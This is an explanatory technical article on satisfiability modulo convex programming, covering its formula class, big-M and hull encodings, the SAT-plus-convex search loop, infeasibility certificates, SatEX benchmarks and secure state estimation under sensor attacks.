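# Satisfiability Modulo Convex Programming (SMC): Combining SAT Solving and Convex Optimization

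## What SMC solves and how to write a problem for it

Satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC) is a method for deciding whether a set of true/false conditions and a set of convex constraints on real numbers can all hold at once. It combines a logic solver with a convex optimization solver, and it came out of research on control systems. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues presented the first version at a conference on hybrid systems in *SMC: Satisfiability Modulo Convex Optimization* (2017), then published the full account with proofs in *Proceedings of the IEEE* (2018). The abbreviation also stands for statistical model checking and sequential Monte Carlo, which are unrelated, so a literature search needs the full name.

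SMC is intended for designing cyber-physical systems, which are physical processes that software senses and steers. One example is a spacecraft approaching a docking port. Its software moves between a few modes (approach, dock, stay docked), and within each mode the craft's position and velocity follow equations over real numbers. A designer who wants to know whether the craft can reach the port by a deadline has to choose the modes and thrusts together, because a logically sound sequence of modes may need more thrust than the engines can produce. One older approach divides the continuous space into cells and searches over them, but according to Shoukry and colleagues, it usually becomes impractical beyond five continuous state variables.

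### The techniques SMC builds on

A SAT solver is a program that finds true/false values satisfying a logical formula, or shows that there are none. Most SAT solvers expect a conjunction ("and", written ∧) of clauses, where each clause is a disjunction ("or", written ∨) of variables and negated variables (¬). The classic algorithm, DPLL, fixes one variable, works out which other values follow, and backtracks when a clause fails. This takes exponential time in the worst case, but Mistry, Callia D’Iddio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Process Systems Engineering*, say modern solvers can handle hundreds of thousands of variables.

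Convex programming works with real variables. A function f is convex if the chord between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph. A convex constraint has the form f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) < 0 with f convex, or h(x) = 0 with h affine (linear plus a constant). The points that satisfy it form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays in the set. A convex program minimizes a convex function under convex constraints and can be solved efficiently. Checking whether a list of convex constraints has a common solution takes time polynomial in the number of constraints and variables.

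Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT solving to formulas whose atoms may be statements about numbers. Mistry and colleagues illustrate it with

(x₁ ≤ 1) ∧ (x₂ ≤ 2) ∧ ((x₁ ≥ 5) ∨ (x₃ ≤ 3)) ∧ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 10).

The SMT solver replaces each inequality with a true/false variable and passes Y₁ ∧ Y₂ ∧ (Y₃ ∨ Y₄) ∧ Y₅ to a SAT solver. Suppose the SAT solver sets all five variables to true. A second program, the theory solver, checks the arithmetic, finds that x₁ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≥ 5 contradict each other, and adds the clause ¬Y₁ ∨ ¬Y₃. The SAT solver must now rely on x₃ ≤ 3, but then the sum is at most 6, so the formula has no solution. (The paper gives x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2, x₃ = 3 as the answer, which violates x₁ ≤ 1.) Linear arithmetic of this kind is decidable, but no algorithm can decide every formula with general nonlinear functions over the reals.

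Mixed-integer convex programming, the main alternative to SMC, is convex optimization in which some variables must be whole numbers. A true/false choice becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1. The solver first allows any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary convex program called the continuous relaxation. It then searches for a whole-number solution by branching on the two values and adding cutting planes, which are inequalities that remove fractional solutions.

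SMC is an SMT method that uses a convex optimizer as its theory solver. It turns convex constraints into Booleans, whereas a mixed-integer solver turns Booleans into real numbers. Each convex program that SMC solves contains only the constraints that the current logical assignment switches on, while a mixed-integer relaxation may contain nearly all the variables and constraints of the original problem. Shoukry and colleagues expect SMC to be faster when the logic is intricate, but they acknowledge that mixed-integer solvers can be faster when it is simple. SMC looks for any solution, not the best one, so a designer who cares about fuel has to add a fuel limit as a constraint.

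*CalCS* (Nuzzo, Puggelli and colleagues, 2010) combined a SAT solver with convex optimization before SMC did so in 2017. It also accepted negated convex constraints, but it replaced them with conservative approximations and so could not settle every formula that contained them. Pierluigi Nuzzo, Sanjit Seshia and Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, who wrote *CalCS* with Puggelli, later developed SMC with Yasser Shoukry, George Pappas and Paulo Tabuada. SMC excludes negated convex constraints in exchange for a guarantee that its answer is correct up to a chosen numerical tolerance.

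### SMC formulas and the monotone restriction

An SMC formula is a conjunction of clauses. Each clause is either a disjunction of literals or a pseudo-Boolean predicate, which is a linear constraint with integer coefficients on Boolean variables, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. For example, b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1 means that the system is in exactly one of three modes. A literal may be a Boolean variable, its negation, a constant (true or false), a convex constraint or a negated convex constraint. A monotone SMC formula has the same grammar but excludes negated convex constraints.

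Boolean variables may still be negated, which allows the most useful pattern, "if b, then g(x) ≤ 0". This is the clause ¬b ∨ (g(x) ≤ 0), which is monotone. The grammar doesn't allow the reverse, "if g(x) ≤ 0, then b", because it negates the constraint on g. To ensure that the functions are convex, Shoukry and colleagues use disciplined convex programming, a set of rules for combining functions from a library so that software can confirm convexity automatically.

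Their example of what a negated constraint does is a formula in two real variables:

b ∧ (x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 0) ∧ (¬b ∨ (x₁² + x₂² − 1 ≥ 0)).

The first clause makes b true, so both constraints on x must hold. One keeps x in the disk with centre (1, 0) and radius √2. The other, a reversed convex constraint, keeps x out of the interior of the unit disk around the origin. The solutions form a crescent with tips at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both tips are solutions but their midpoint, (0, 0), is not, so the set is not convex and the guarantees of a convex solver no longer apply.

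The restriction matters only for convex functions that are not affine. The negation of an affine inequality is also convex (x − 3 ≤ 0 becomes 3 − x < 0), and a negated affine equation h(x) = 0 splits into h(x) < 0 or −h(x) < 0.

Safety distances are a case where it does bite. Take a craft at (ζ₁, ζ₂) in a plane that must stay at least 100 m from a target at the origin, with distance in the maximum norm, the larger of |ζ₁| and |ζ₂|. This norm is a convex function. An upper bound on it is a convex constraint, but a lower bound leaves the plane with a square hole in it. The repair is to notice that a point lies outside the hole exactly when it is on or beyond one of the four sides:

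(ζ₁ ≥ 100) ∨ (ζ₁ ≤ −100) ∨ (ζ₂ ≥ 100) ∨ (ζ₂ ≤ −100).

Each literal is linear, so the clause is allowed in a monotone formula. Shoukry and colleagues' docking model needs this repair too. It uses a single constraint to require a maximum-norm distance of at least 100 m during the approach. They class the resulting formula as monotone, but that constraint is not convex as written. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use the disjunctive form for collisions between robots in three dimensions, with six one-sided conditions and a pseudo-Boolean predicate that requires at least one of them to hold. Mistry and colleagues write the rule that two rectangles must not overlap as the same kind of four-way disjunction.

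The repair does not work for Euclidean distance, because the hole is then round. The midpoint of any two points on the hole's boundary lies inside the hole, so a convex piece of the allowed region can contain at most one boundary point, and no finite number of pieces can cover the whole boundary. *Regularity in mixed-integer convex representability* (Lubin, Zadik and Vielma, 2017) uses the same midpoint argument to show that a ring between two circles has no mixed-integer convex formulation, so switching to mixed-integer convex programming does not help. A modeller can enclose the round hole in a polygon and write one linear literal per side, but this also excludes a few positions that are far enough away.

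### From a formula to convex programs

The monotone restriction earns its keep in Proposition IV.7 of the 2018 paper. Suppose the craft must also stay within 150 m of the origin in Euclidean distance, which is a convex constraint:

(ζ₁² + ζ₂² − 150² ≤ 0) ∧ ((ζ₁ ≥ 100) ∨ (ζ₁ ≤ −100) ∨ (ζ₂ ≥ 100) ∨ (ζ₂ ≤ −100)).

The first step puts an auxiliary variable, a true/false variable, in place of each convex constraint. Here that gives a₀ ∧ (a₁ ∨ a₂ ∨ a₃ ∨ a₄), the propositional abstraction φ_B of the formula φ. The second step adds one implication per constraint, from the auxiliary variable to the constraint it stands for. The result is the monotone convex expansion:

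φ′ = φ_B ∧ (a₀ → g₀(x) ≤ 0) ∧ (a₁ → g₁(x) ≤ 0) ∧ …

A constraint may hold even when its aᵢ is false. Requiring a false aᵢ to mean a violated constraint would bring back the negated constraints, and omitting this requirement does no harm. In the example, the SAT solver might set a₀ and a₁ to true and the rest to false, and the convex solver might return the point (105, 105). This point also satisfies ζ₂ ≥ 100, although a₃ is false. Changing a₃ to true removes the mismatch and cannot make any clause false, because a₃ appears in the abstraction only without a negation.

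The general proof applies the same step to all constraints at once, resetting every aᵢ in a solution of φ′ to the actual truth value of its constraint at that solution. The implications ensure that every true aᵢ stays true, so values change only from false to true, and all clauses of φ_B still hold. Each aᵢ now agrees with its constraint, so the original formula holds as well. Conversely, setting the aᵢ in the same way turns any solution of φ into a solution of φ′, so either both formulas have a solution or neither does.

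Each assignment that satisfies φ_B reduces the problem to one convex program. An implication with a false aᵢ holds automatically, and an implication with a true aᵢ requires its convex constraint to hold. The program consists of all the constraints required in this way, which must hold simultaneously. In the example, 15 assignments satisfy the abstraction. Seven of them have no solution because they require the craft to be on opposite sides of the target at once. The other eight each restrict the craft to a piece of the disk cut off by one or two straight lines. Since there are finitely many assignments, solving finitely many convex programs decides whether the formula is satisfiable. The number of programs can grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so the method's practical value depends on infeasibility certificates, which are learned clauses that let the solver skip most of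 the programs.

### How general the class is

Shoukry and colleagues also prove a converse (Theorem IV.10) for formulas over Boolean variables, pseudo-Boolean predicates and nonlinear real constraints. If the satisfiability of any such formula reduces to a finite disjunction of convex programs, the formula can be expressed as a monotone SMC formula. They therefore call monotone SMC formulas the most general class that finitely many convex programs can solve.

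The theorem is about what formulas can express. Its proof starts from the finite disjunction, gives each program a Boolean label, and uses the distributive law to multiply everything out into clauses. The theorem has to be about which solutions a formula has, because if only the yes/no answer had to match, the constants "true" and "false" would be enough for every formula. It doesn't limit the formula's size. Each clause produced by multiplying out takes one constraint from each program, so ten programs of five constraints each give 5¹⁰ clauses, nearly ten million, before adding the labels. A modeller would instead encode the same problem in 51 clauses, using ten selector variables, fifty implications from selectors to constraints, and one clause requiring some selector to be true.

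Corollary IV.11 states that monotone SMC formulas include every SAT problem and every mixed-integer convex feasibility problem. For the mixed-integer half, the proof writes out a separate copy of the convex constraints for each assignment of the binary variables, so thirty binary variables require more than a billion copies. A direct translation is much smaller. It adds a real variable y for each Boolean b, with the two clauses b → (y = 1) and ¬b → (y = 0), and uses y in the original constraints. Mistry and colleagues link Boolean and binary variables this way in a packing model. Thirty binary variables then add only sixty clauses, which makes the inclusion useful in practice. The inclusion does require a finite number of integer assignments. Lubin and colleagues show that a mixed-integer problem with unbounded integers can describe an infinite union of convex sets, in which case the enumeration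 would never end.

### The big-M objection and the reply to it

In the other direction, from SMC to mixed-integer programming, Shoukry and colleagues argued in 2017, and again in 2018, that a translation often fails without approximation. Their example is φ = ¬b ∨ (x − 3 < 0). The usual mixed-integer encoding is the "big-M" method, which chooses a large constant M and writes

x − 3 < (1 − b) · M.

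When b = 1, the right side is zero and the constraint applies. When b = 0, the right side is M, which is meant to be large enough that the constraint has no effect. For any M, the pair (b, x) = (0, M + 3) satisfies φ because b is false, but it violates the encoding, which would require M < M.

The example works because x may be arbitrarily large. If x never exceeds 100, any M above 97 gives an exact encoding. Nguyen and Pulsipher (2026), in *Solution Methods for Infinite-Dimensional Generalized Disjunctive Programming*, give the general rule that, for non-strict constraints, M must be at least the maximum of the constraint function over the domain. Engineering variables are usually bounded. For example, the docking problem starts within 10 km of the target, and one of SMC's methods for finding certificates assumes a bounded domain.

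A valid M can still cause problems if it is too large. Suppose the solver tries x = 50. With M = 97, the continuous relaxation allows b up to about 0.52, which clearly conflicts with b = 1. With M = 10,000,000, it allows b = 0.9999953, and a solver that accepts values within 0.00001 of a whole number would report b as true even though x is far above 3. This example gives some support to the SMC paper's concern that big-M can affect correctness. A large M can also slow the solver. *On handling indicator constraints in mixed integer programming* describes classification problems that big-M models could not solve in practice, where aggressively tightening variable bounds was the crucial remedy. Big-M is still widely used because, as *Exact Hull Reformulation for Quadratically Constrained Generalized Disjunctive Programs* (2025) notes, it is simple and adds no variables or constraints.

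The main alternative, the hull reformulation, gives each branch of a disjunction its own copy of the variables and uses the binary variables to switch the copies on and off. Nguyen and Pulsipher write that it gives the tightest relaxation of a single disjunction but requires a larger model. They also review several methods that fall between it and big-M.

The standard hull form also relies on variable bounds, but Lubin and colleagues removed that requirement. They attach to each copy xⁱ, with its switch zᵢ, the convex constraint ‖xⁱ‖² ≤ zᵢ · tᵢ, where tᵢ is a free nonnegative variable. If zᵢ = 0, the copy must be zero; if zᵢ = 1, tᵢ can be as large as necessary. Any finite union of closed convex sets, or of projections of such sets, therefore has an exact formulation with binary variables that needs neither M nor bounds. This includes the strict inequality x < 3, which is the projection of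 the closed convex set (3 − x) · y ≥ 1 with x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 0. *Mixed-integer convex representability* (2016) had announced a complete characterization for finitely many integer assignments before either SMC paper appeared. The example therefore shows a weakness of one encoding, and SMC has to be justified by its efficiency. Lubin and colleagues warn, however, that the squared norm can cause computational trouble.

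Commercial solvers offer a more practical way around M. They support indicator constraints, in which a binary variable b determines whether a linear constraint must hold. Gurobi's manual page *Constraints* lists them among the built-in types. Tobias Achterberg of Gurobi explained how they work in a forum thread opened by Mlika Zoubeir (2016), *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?* Gurobi replaces the indicator with a slack variable s ≥ 0, the amount by which the linear constraint may be violated, and a rule that b and s cannot both be nonzero. It converts the rule into a big-M inequality if the model's bounds yield a small enough M, and otherwise enforces it by branching. Xpress, another commercial solver, works similarly. FICO's *INDLINBIGM* gives 100,000 as the default for the largest M at which Xpress adds a linearized version of the constraint.

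AIMMS's *Indicator Constraints* describes indicators as controlling only linear constraints. To make b imply a nonlinear constraint g(x) ≤ 0, where g is convex and defined everywhere, one can add a free variable t, always enforce g(x) ≤ t, and use the indicator to enforce t ≤ 0 when b is true. Gurobi excludes strict inequalities to avoid confusion over numerical tolerances. SMC has little advantage here, because its own tolerance also turns f(x) < 0 into f(x) ≤ δ for some small δ.

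Some mixed-integer methods resemble SMC in structure. As Nguyen and Pulsipher describe it, logic-based outer approximation fixes all the logical variables, solves the remaining continuous problem, and uses the result to refine a master problem that picks the next assignment. *Generalized Disjunctive Programming with Derivative-Free Configuration Search* (2026) describes a variant that adds "no-good cuts", each of which excludes a discrete assignment already evaluated. Both methods use a mixed-integer program to choose the next assignment, whereas SMC uses a SAT solver.

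## How the solver searches and explains conflicts

SMC's main procedure, Algorithm 1 in the 2018 paper by Shoukry and colleagues, alternates between a SAT solver and a convex solver. A formula in one real variable is enough to show each step:

(a₁ ∨ a₄) ∧ a₂ ∧ a₃, with a₁: x ≤ 1, a₂: x ≥ 3, a₃: x ≤ 5, a₄: x ≤ 4.

This is already the abstraction, with one auxiliary variable for each convex constraint.

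### The search loop

The algorithm builds the abstraction, records which constraint belongs to which aᵢ, and runs the SAT solver on the Boolean part alone. Three assignments satisfy this part, because a₂, a₃ and at least one of a₁ and a₄ must be true. Suppose the SAT solver sets a₁, a₂ and a₃ to true and a₄ to false. The convex solver then checks whether any x satisfies x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 5.

It does this with the sum-of-slacks program, numbered (25) in the paper. Each constraint, written as g(x) ≤ 0, gets a slack s, the amount by which the solution may exceed the limit. The program minimizes the total:

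minimize |s₁| + |s₂| + |s₃| subject to x − 1 ≤ s₁, 3 − x ≤ s₂, x − 5 ≤ s₃.

Large enough slacks satisfy any set of constraints, so the program has a feasible point even when the original constraints conflict. Here the minimum total slack is 2. Moving x from 1 towards 3 reduces the violation of x ≥ 3 as fast as it increases the violation of x ≤ 1.

The algorithm now adds an infeasibility certificate, a clause that rules out a combination of constraints that cannot all hold. The conflict involves only a₁ and a₂, so ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ is a valid certificate. Since a₂ must be true, the new clause makes a₁ false, which makes a₄ true. The second assignment therefore selects a₂, a₃ and a₄. Their constraints all hold at x = 3 with zero slack, so the algorithm returns SAT with that value. It would have returned UNSAT if no assignment had satisfied the abstraction and the added clauses.

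The loop terminates because there are finitely many assignments, and each pass either finds a solution or excludes at least the assignment it just tested. Certificates contain only auxiliary variables, so each one applies whatever values the formula's other Boolean variables take. With n convex constraints, the loop can run at most 2ⁿ times.

### What the tolerance guarantees

Convex solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they rarely return a total slack of exactly zero. Algorithm 1 therefore accepts any total up to a user-chosen tolerance δ. Shoukry and colleagues describe what its answers mean using a definition adapted from Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012). A δ-relaxation of a formula loosens each constraint by its own nonnegative amount, with the amounts adding up to at most δ. An algorithm is δ-complete if it returns SAT only when some δ-relaxation has a solution, and UNSAT only when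 the original formula has none.

For a single assignment, let p* be the true minimum of the total slack. If the chosen constraints have a common solution, p* is zero and the algorithm accepts the assignment. If p* is greater than δ, the algorithm rejects it. Between 0 and δ, the exact constraints conflict but a relaxed version does not, and the definition allows either answer. Shoukry and colleagues consider this acceptable in practice, because a formula whose truth depends on such a small change usually indicates a fragile system or model.

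An UNSAT result therefore means that no exact solution exists, while a SAT result guarantees only a near-solution. In the example, the algorithm rejects the first assignment when δ = 0.001, but with δ = 2 it could accept that assignment and return x = 2, which violates both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3. A designer who needs the original limits to hold can tighten every inequality by δ in advance, although this does not work for equations. Scaling also matters because the total may combine quantities in different units, such as metres and newtons.

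The 2018 paper gives δ a positive lower limit that depends on machine precision, about 10⁻¹⁶ in double-precision arithmetic. This corrects the 2017 claim by Shoukry and colleagues that the numerical error could be made arbitrarily small. The 2018 proof assumes that some point always attains the minimum total slack, which is not always true. For example, the constraint eˣ ≤ 0 has no solution, but a sufficiently negative x makes the required slack arbitrarily small. The algorithm can therefore return SAT for this constraint however small δ is. That result is still correct under the definition, because eˣ ≤ δ has a solution. Bounding x removes the problem.

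### Trivial, IIS-based and slack-based certificates

Shorter certificates exclude more assignments. Twenty constraints have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 assignments. A clause with 20 literals excludes one of them, while a clause with two literals excludes 262,144. But finding a shorter clause usually requires solving more convex programs. The table gives the number of convex programs solved after a program with n constraints fails, as reported in the 2018 paper, and the clause length in the running example.

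| Certificate | Convex programs | Clause length | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | n | 3 |
| Smallest IIS | exponential in n | shortest possible | 2 |
| Any IIS | logarithmic in n, linear in the size of the IIS | at most n, with no unnecessary literal | 2 |
| Slack-based | logarithmic in n, linear in the clause length | at most n | 2 or 3 |
| Prefix-based | 1 | at most n | 2, in the order a₁, a₂, a₃ |

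The trivial certificate negates every auxiliary variable that was true, which gives ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ ∨ ¬a₃ in the example. It requires no computation beyond the feasibility test, but it can let the solver run into the same conflict again. If the SAT solver had started by setting all four variables to true, the trivial certificate would have excluded only that assignment. The solver might then have set only a₁, a₂ and a₃ to true, which fails for the same reason.

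An irreducibly inconsistent set (IIS) is a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any single constraint is removed. Deletion filtering finds an IIS by leaving out each constraint in turn and dropping it permanently if the rest still conflict. Given x ≤ 1, x ≥ 3 and x ≤ 5, it keeps x ≤ 1 because the other two are compatible without it, and keeps x ≥ 3 for the same reason. It drops x ≤ 5 because the first two still conflict. The certificate is therefore ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the Boolean variables for x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 3.

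This takes one convex program per constraint, but a binary search is faster. It puts the constraints in a list and looks for the shortest conflicting initial segment, whose last constraint must belong to the conflict. It then moves that constraint to the front and repeats. With 1,000 constraints and a conflict between two of them, the search takes about 20 programs. Finding the smallest IIS is much harder and can require testing every subset. The 2017 paper listed the complexity of an IIS certificate as exponential, and the 2018 version separates finding any IIS from finding the smallest one.

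Algorithm 2 uses the slacks to find a short clause while solving fewer convex programs. It sorts the constraints by slack and starts with the one with the least. It then adds the others one at a time, largest slack first, until the set has no solution. Shoukry and colleagues conjecture that the constraints with the largest slacks are the most likely to conflict with the one with the smallest.

In the example, the algorithm can return a longer clause than necessary. Every x between 1 and 3 gives the same total slack of 2. At x = 1 the slacks are (0, 2, 0), so a₁ and a₃ tie for the smallest. If the sort puts a₁ first, adding a₂ produces a conflict and the clause has two literals. If it puts a₃ first, adding a₂ gives the compatible pair x ≤ 5 and x ≥ 3, so the algorithm must also add a₁ and the clause has three literals. At x = 2 the slacks are (1, 1, 0), so a₃ alone has the smallest slack and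 the clause always has three literals. Interior-point methods, a common way to solve convex programs, tend to stop in the middle of such a range. The three-literal clause is still valid, and solving one more convex program to test the set without its starting constraint would shorten it.

Dual variables avoid this tie. A constraint's dual variable measures how much the minimum total slack falls per unit of loosening in that constraint. In the example, the values are 1, 1 and 0 for every x in the range, which singles out a₁ and a₂. The two left-hand sides, x − 1 and 3 − x, always sum to 2, so they cannot both be zero or less. *Contract-Based Architecture Exploration of Cyber-Physical Systems via Satisfiability Modulo Convex Programming* (Xiao and Nuzzo, 2026) builds its certificates from the constraints with positive dual variables. Finding this set requires no further convex programs, and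 the set always contains an IIS. It may not be minimal, however, because the clause can include two separate conflicts if they occur at once.

### Prefix-based certificates

In some problems, the constraints have a natural order. Suppose a robot crosses a workspace divided into regions. The SAT solver chooses a route, with one region per time step, and the convex solver checks whether the robot can follow it. If the first three steps are impossible, so is every route that begins with them. The useful certificate is therefore the shortest impossible prefix of the route.

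Shoukry and colleagues illustrate the structure with this formula, in which each bᵢ also switches on a convex constraint:

(b₀ ∨ b₁) ∧ (b₀ → b₃) ∧ (b₁ → (b₂ ∨ b₃)) ∧ (b₂ → b₄) ∧ (b₃ → b₄).

The formula describes a map in which the robot starts in region 0 or 1 and finishes in region 4. Suppose the SAT solver chooses regions 1, 3 and 4. Setting the unused b₀ and b₂ to false leaves b₁ ∧ (b₁ → b₃) ∧ (b₃ → b₄), a chain in which each step requires the next. A formula is prefix-ordered for an assignment if setting the assignment's false variables to false leaves a formula that implies such a chain. (The 2017 paper defined a similar class called "ordered positive unate".) Other problems lack this structure, such as estimating a system's state when an attacker may have corrupted some sensors. In that problem, setting b₀ to false in a clause such as b₀ ∨ b₁ ∨ b₂ leaves b₁ ∨ b₂, and neither variable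 requires the other.

For prefix-ordered formulas, Algorithm 3 combines the feasibility test and the certificate in one optimization, called Problem 2. It takes the sum-of-slacks program, with the constraints in route order, and adds a condition for each constraint after the first:

(s̄/δ) · (|s₁| + … + |sᵢ₋₁|) ≤ |sᵢ|.

The domain must be bounded, and s̄ is an upper bound on the total slack the constraints can require anywhere in it. A lower bound on |sᵢ| is not a convex constraint, but requiring sᵢ ≥ 0 and dropping the absolute values makes it linear. Under this constraint, any slack early in the route forces much larger slacks later, so in the optimal solution the first significant slack comes as late as possible.

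The running example works the same way in the order a₁, a₂, a₃. If x lies between 0 and 10, the four constraints require at most s̄ = 20, and δ = 0.02, so s̄/δ = 1,000. At x = 1, the slacks are 0, 2 and 2,000. At x = 3, the first slack is 2, which forces the second to 2,000 and the third to 2,002,000, so the minimum leaves almost no slack on x ≤ 1.

By Theorem VI.8, the point x solves the formula if the slacks add up to at most δ. Otherwise, let k be the first position at which the running total exceeds δ. The clause ¬a₁ ∨ … ∨ ¬aₖ, with the aᵢ numbered in route order, is then a valid certificate for the shortest infeasible prefix. In the example, k = 2, which gives ¬a₁ ∨ ¬a₂ again.

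The shortest prefix may still include constraints that the conflict does not need. For example, suppose a robot starts at 0, moves at most 1 metre per step, and must be between 1 and 2 metres after one step and between 3 and 4 metres after two. The second requirement is impossible even without the first, but the prefix certificate includes both.

Computing s̄ can also be harder than Shoukry and colleagues suggest when they describe it as a convex program that is easy to solve in advance. For a given x, the required slack is the sum of the constraint violations, which is a convex function of x. Computing s̄ means maximizing this function, which is generally a hard, non-convex problem. Summing separate upper bounds for the individual constraints gives a safe substitute, but it raises the ratio s̄/δ.

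A high ratio causes numerical trouble, as a calculation from inequality (35) in the paper's appendix shows. If the slacks up to some step add up to S, the slack m steps later must be at least

S · (s̄/δ) · (1 + s̄/δ)ᵐ⁻¹.

With s̄/δ = 1,000, ten steps multiply S by 1,000 × 1,001⁹, or about 10³⁰. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, so from the sixth step on, adding S to the later slack doesn't change the stored value. The same factor magnifies small errors in the early slacks. On a long route, the solver may fail or report the wrong prefix. If the prefix is too short, its clause could exclude valid routes and lead to a false UNSAT.

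An implementation can guard against this by testing the reported prefix with an ordinary sum-of-slacks program. It can also skip Problem 2 and find the prefix by binary search, which avoids large multipliers. For a 20-step route, the search takes at most five ordinary programs, so using Problem 2 instead reduces the number of programs only modestly.

### SatEX and recent alternatives

Shoukry and colleagues implemented the algorithms in a prototype called SatEX. SatEX uses Z3, Microsoft's SMT solver, for the Boolean search and CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimizer, for the convex programs. CPLEX handles linear, convex quadratic and second-order cone constraints, but not general convex functions such as exponentials, so SatEX can solve only some of the problems the theory covers.

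CyPhyLab, Paulo Tabuada's laboratory at UCLA, listed SatEX on its download page in May 2026, and DesCyPhy, Pierluigi Nuzzo's group, includes it on its *Software* page among the packages it actively develops and supports. Neither page gives a version number or release date, so anyone planning to use SatEX should first check that the download works. A related program, rcpsl's *SMC-LTL*, uses SMC to plan routes for several robots and has a public Python 3 version under the MIT licence. The main loop is also short enough to rebuild around another SAT solver and convex optimizer.

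Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues apply SMC to neural networks in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*. Xiao and Nuzzo extend it to find the cheapest choice of components and connections for a system, such as an aircraft's power network, rather than any valid one. They replace the SAT solver with a binary integer program that returns the cheapest design not yet excluded, then use convex programs to check whether that design meets the requirements. Certificates are meant to remove only invalid designs, so the first design to pass every check is optimal. When part of a design fails, their method also excludes parts of the same shape elsewhere in the system. It accepts only affine constraints, because its checks need to negate them, and runs on Gurobi instead of SatEX.

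Other recent solvers use continuous optimization for the Boolean search itself. In *Thinking Out of the Box*, Zhang, Wu Fung and Kyrillidis (2025) turn Boolean constraints into a function of real variables, with penalty terms replacing explicit limits on the variables' values. Standard machine-learning optimizers such as Adam can then search for a solution. But the original problem is purely Boolean, with no counterpart to SMC's constraints on positions or thrusts.

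Cen, Ebler and Fong (2026), in *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic*, also include real variables. Their solver, FourierSMT, represents true and false as −1 and 1 but lets the search use any value in between. It replaces the abrupt change at the edge of each linear inequality with a smooth one, so gradient descent can adjust all the variables together. It then gradually reduces the smoothing, rounds the Boolean values and checks the result. The calculations can run in parallel on graphics processors, whereas each pass of SMC's loop needs the certificate from the previous one. On scheduling and placement problems, Cen and colleagues report speedups of up to eight times over leading SMT solvers. But FourierSMT handles only linear inequalities, and it can stop at a point that satisfies most but not all of the constraints, in which case it returns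 UNKNOWN. It never returns UNSAT, so it cannot replace SMC when a designer needs proof that no solution exists.

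## What the applications and speed tests showed

In 2018, Shoukry and colleagues tested SatEX on generated formulas and on three design problems: finding corrupted sensors, planning robot motion and docking a spacecraft. They compared it mainly with CPLEX and Z3, the two programs it uses internally, to show what combining them adds. They gave CPLEX each problem as a mixed-integer program and Z3 each problem as an SMT formula. All runs used an Intel Core i7 processor with 16 GB of memory.

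### Generated formulas

Shoukry and colleagues generated formulas by selecting between 1,000 and 130,000 Boolean constraints, over at most 4,288 Boolean variables, from the 2014 SAT competition. They then added clauses of the form ¬bᵢ ∨ (hᵢ(x) ≤ 0), where each hᵢ is a random affine function of 100 real variables. CPLEX was faster than SatEX below about 15,000 Boolean constraints. On the largest formulas, SatEX was four to five orders of magnitude faster than CPLEX and more than one order of magnitude faster than Z3.

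A second series of tests held the number of Boolean constraints at 7,000 and raised the number of real variables from 500 to 13,000. Z3 reached its ten-minute limit on formulas with more than 1,500 real variables. SatEX was about twice as fast as CPLEX at first, but its lead shrank as the number of real variables grew. Because SatEX led here with only 7,000 Boolean constraints, the figure of 15,000 is not a general threshold.

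SatEX could solve these formulas in one iteration because their Boolean parts had solutions and their affine constraints were compatible. The series shows that a SAT solver processes a large set of clauses much faster than a mixed-integer solver does, but it doesn't test infeasibility certificates, because SatEX never needed one.

The nine unsatisfiable formulas do not test certificates either, because the Boolean part of each was already contradictory. The SAT solver could reject them without solving a convex program. They had 225 to 960 Boolean clauses and 500 real variables. SatEX was about a hundred times faster than CPLEX on them and, unsurprisingly, about as fast as Z3, since it uses Z3 as its SAT solver.

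### Finding corrupted sensors

The application tests do involve conflicts between the logic and the real numbers. In secure state estimation, an attacker has falsified the readings of some sensors, and a controller has to work out the true state of the system anyway. Let bᵢ mean that sensor i is corrupted, and suppose that at most k of the p sensors are. The formula is

(b₁ + … + bₚ ≤ k) ∧ (¬b₁ → ‖Y₁ − H₁x‖² ≤ υ) ∧ … ∧ (¬bₚ → ‖Yₚ − Hₚx‖² ≤ υ).

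Here x is the state, Yᵢ holds the readings of sensor i over a period of time, Hᵢ is the matrix that predicts those readings from the state, and υ is the upper bound on the squared error of an unattacked sensor.

For example, five thermometers might measure the same temperature x and read 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 25 and 10.0. At most one is corrupted, and an uncorrupted one is off by at most 0.2, so k = 1, every Hᵢ is 1 and υ = 0.04. If the SAT solver first treats all five as uncorrupted, sensor 1 requires x to be between 9.8 and 10.2, while sensor 4 requires it to be between 24.8 and 25.2. The certificate for this conflict implies that sensor 1 or sensor 4 is corrupted. If the SAT solver then treats sensor 1 as corrupted, sensors 2 and 4 conflict in the same way, so sensor 2 or sensor 4 must also be corrupted. Since at most one sensor is corrupted, it must be sensor 4. The other four readings are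 consistent with any temperature from 9.9 to 10.1.

A more careful attacker could have made sensor 4 read 10.2. That reading is compatible with the other four, so the solver would accept it. When sensors are noisy, some small attacks will always go undetected, but the damage they do is limited.

Shoukry and colleagues ran this problem with up to 200 sensors. SatEX was up to ten times faster than CPLEX, and its advantage grew with the number of sensors. Z3 exceeded ten minutes every time, possibly because the quadratic constraints required slower nonlinear arithmetic. IIS-based certificates were often no better than slack-based ones because they took longer to find.

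SatEX had a specialized predecessor for this task, IMHOTEP-SMT, which Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues presented in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014). They used an existing theorem to state when the problem has a single answer. Suppose there is no noise and at most s sensors are corrupted. The readings then uniquely determine the true state and the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed, meaning that the remaining readings still determine the state. The number is 2s because two explanations can each involve a different set of s corrupted sensors, and the readings from all the other sensors must then fit both states.

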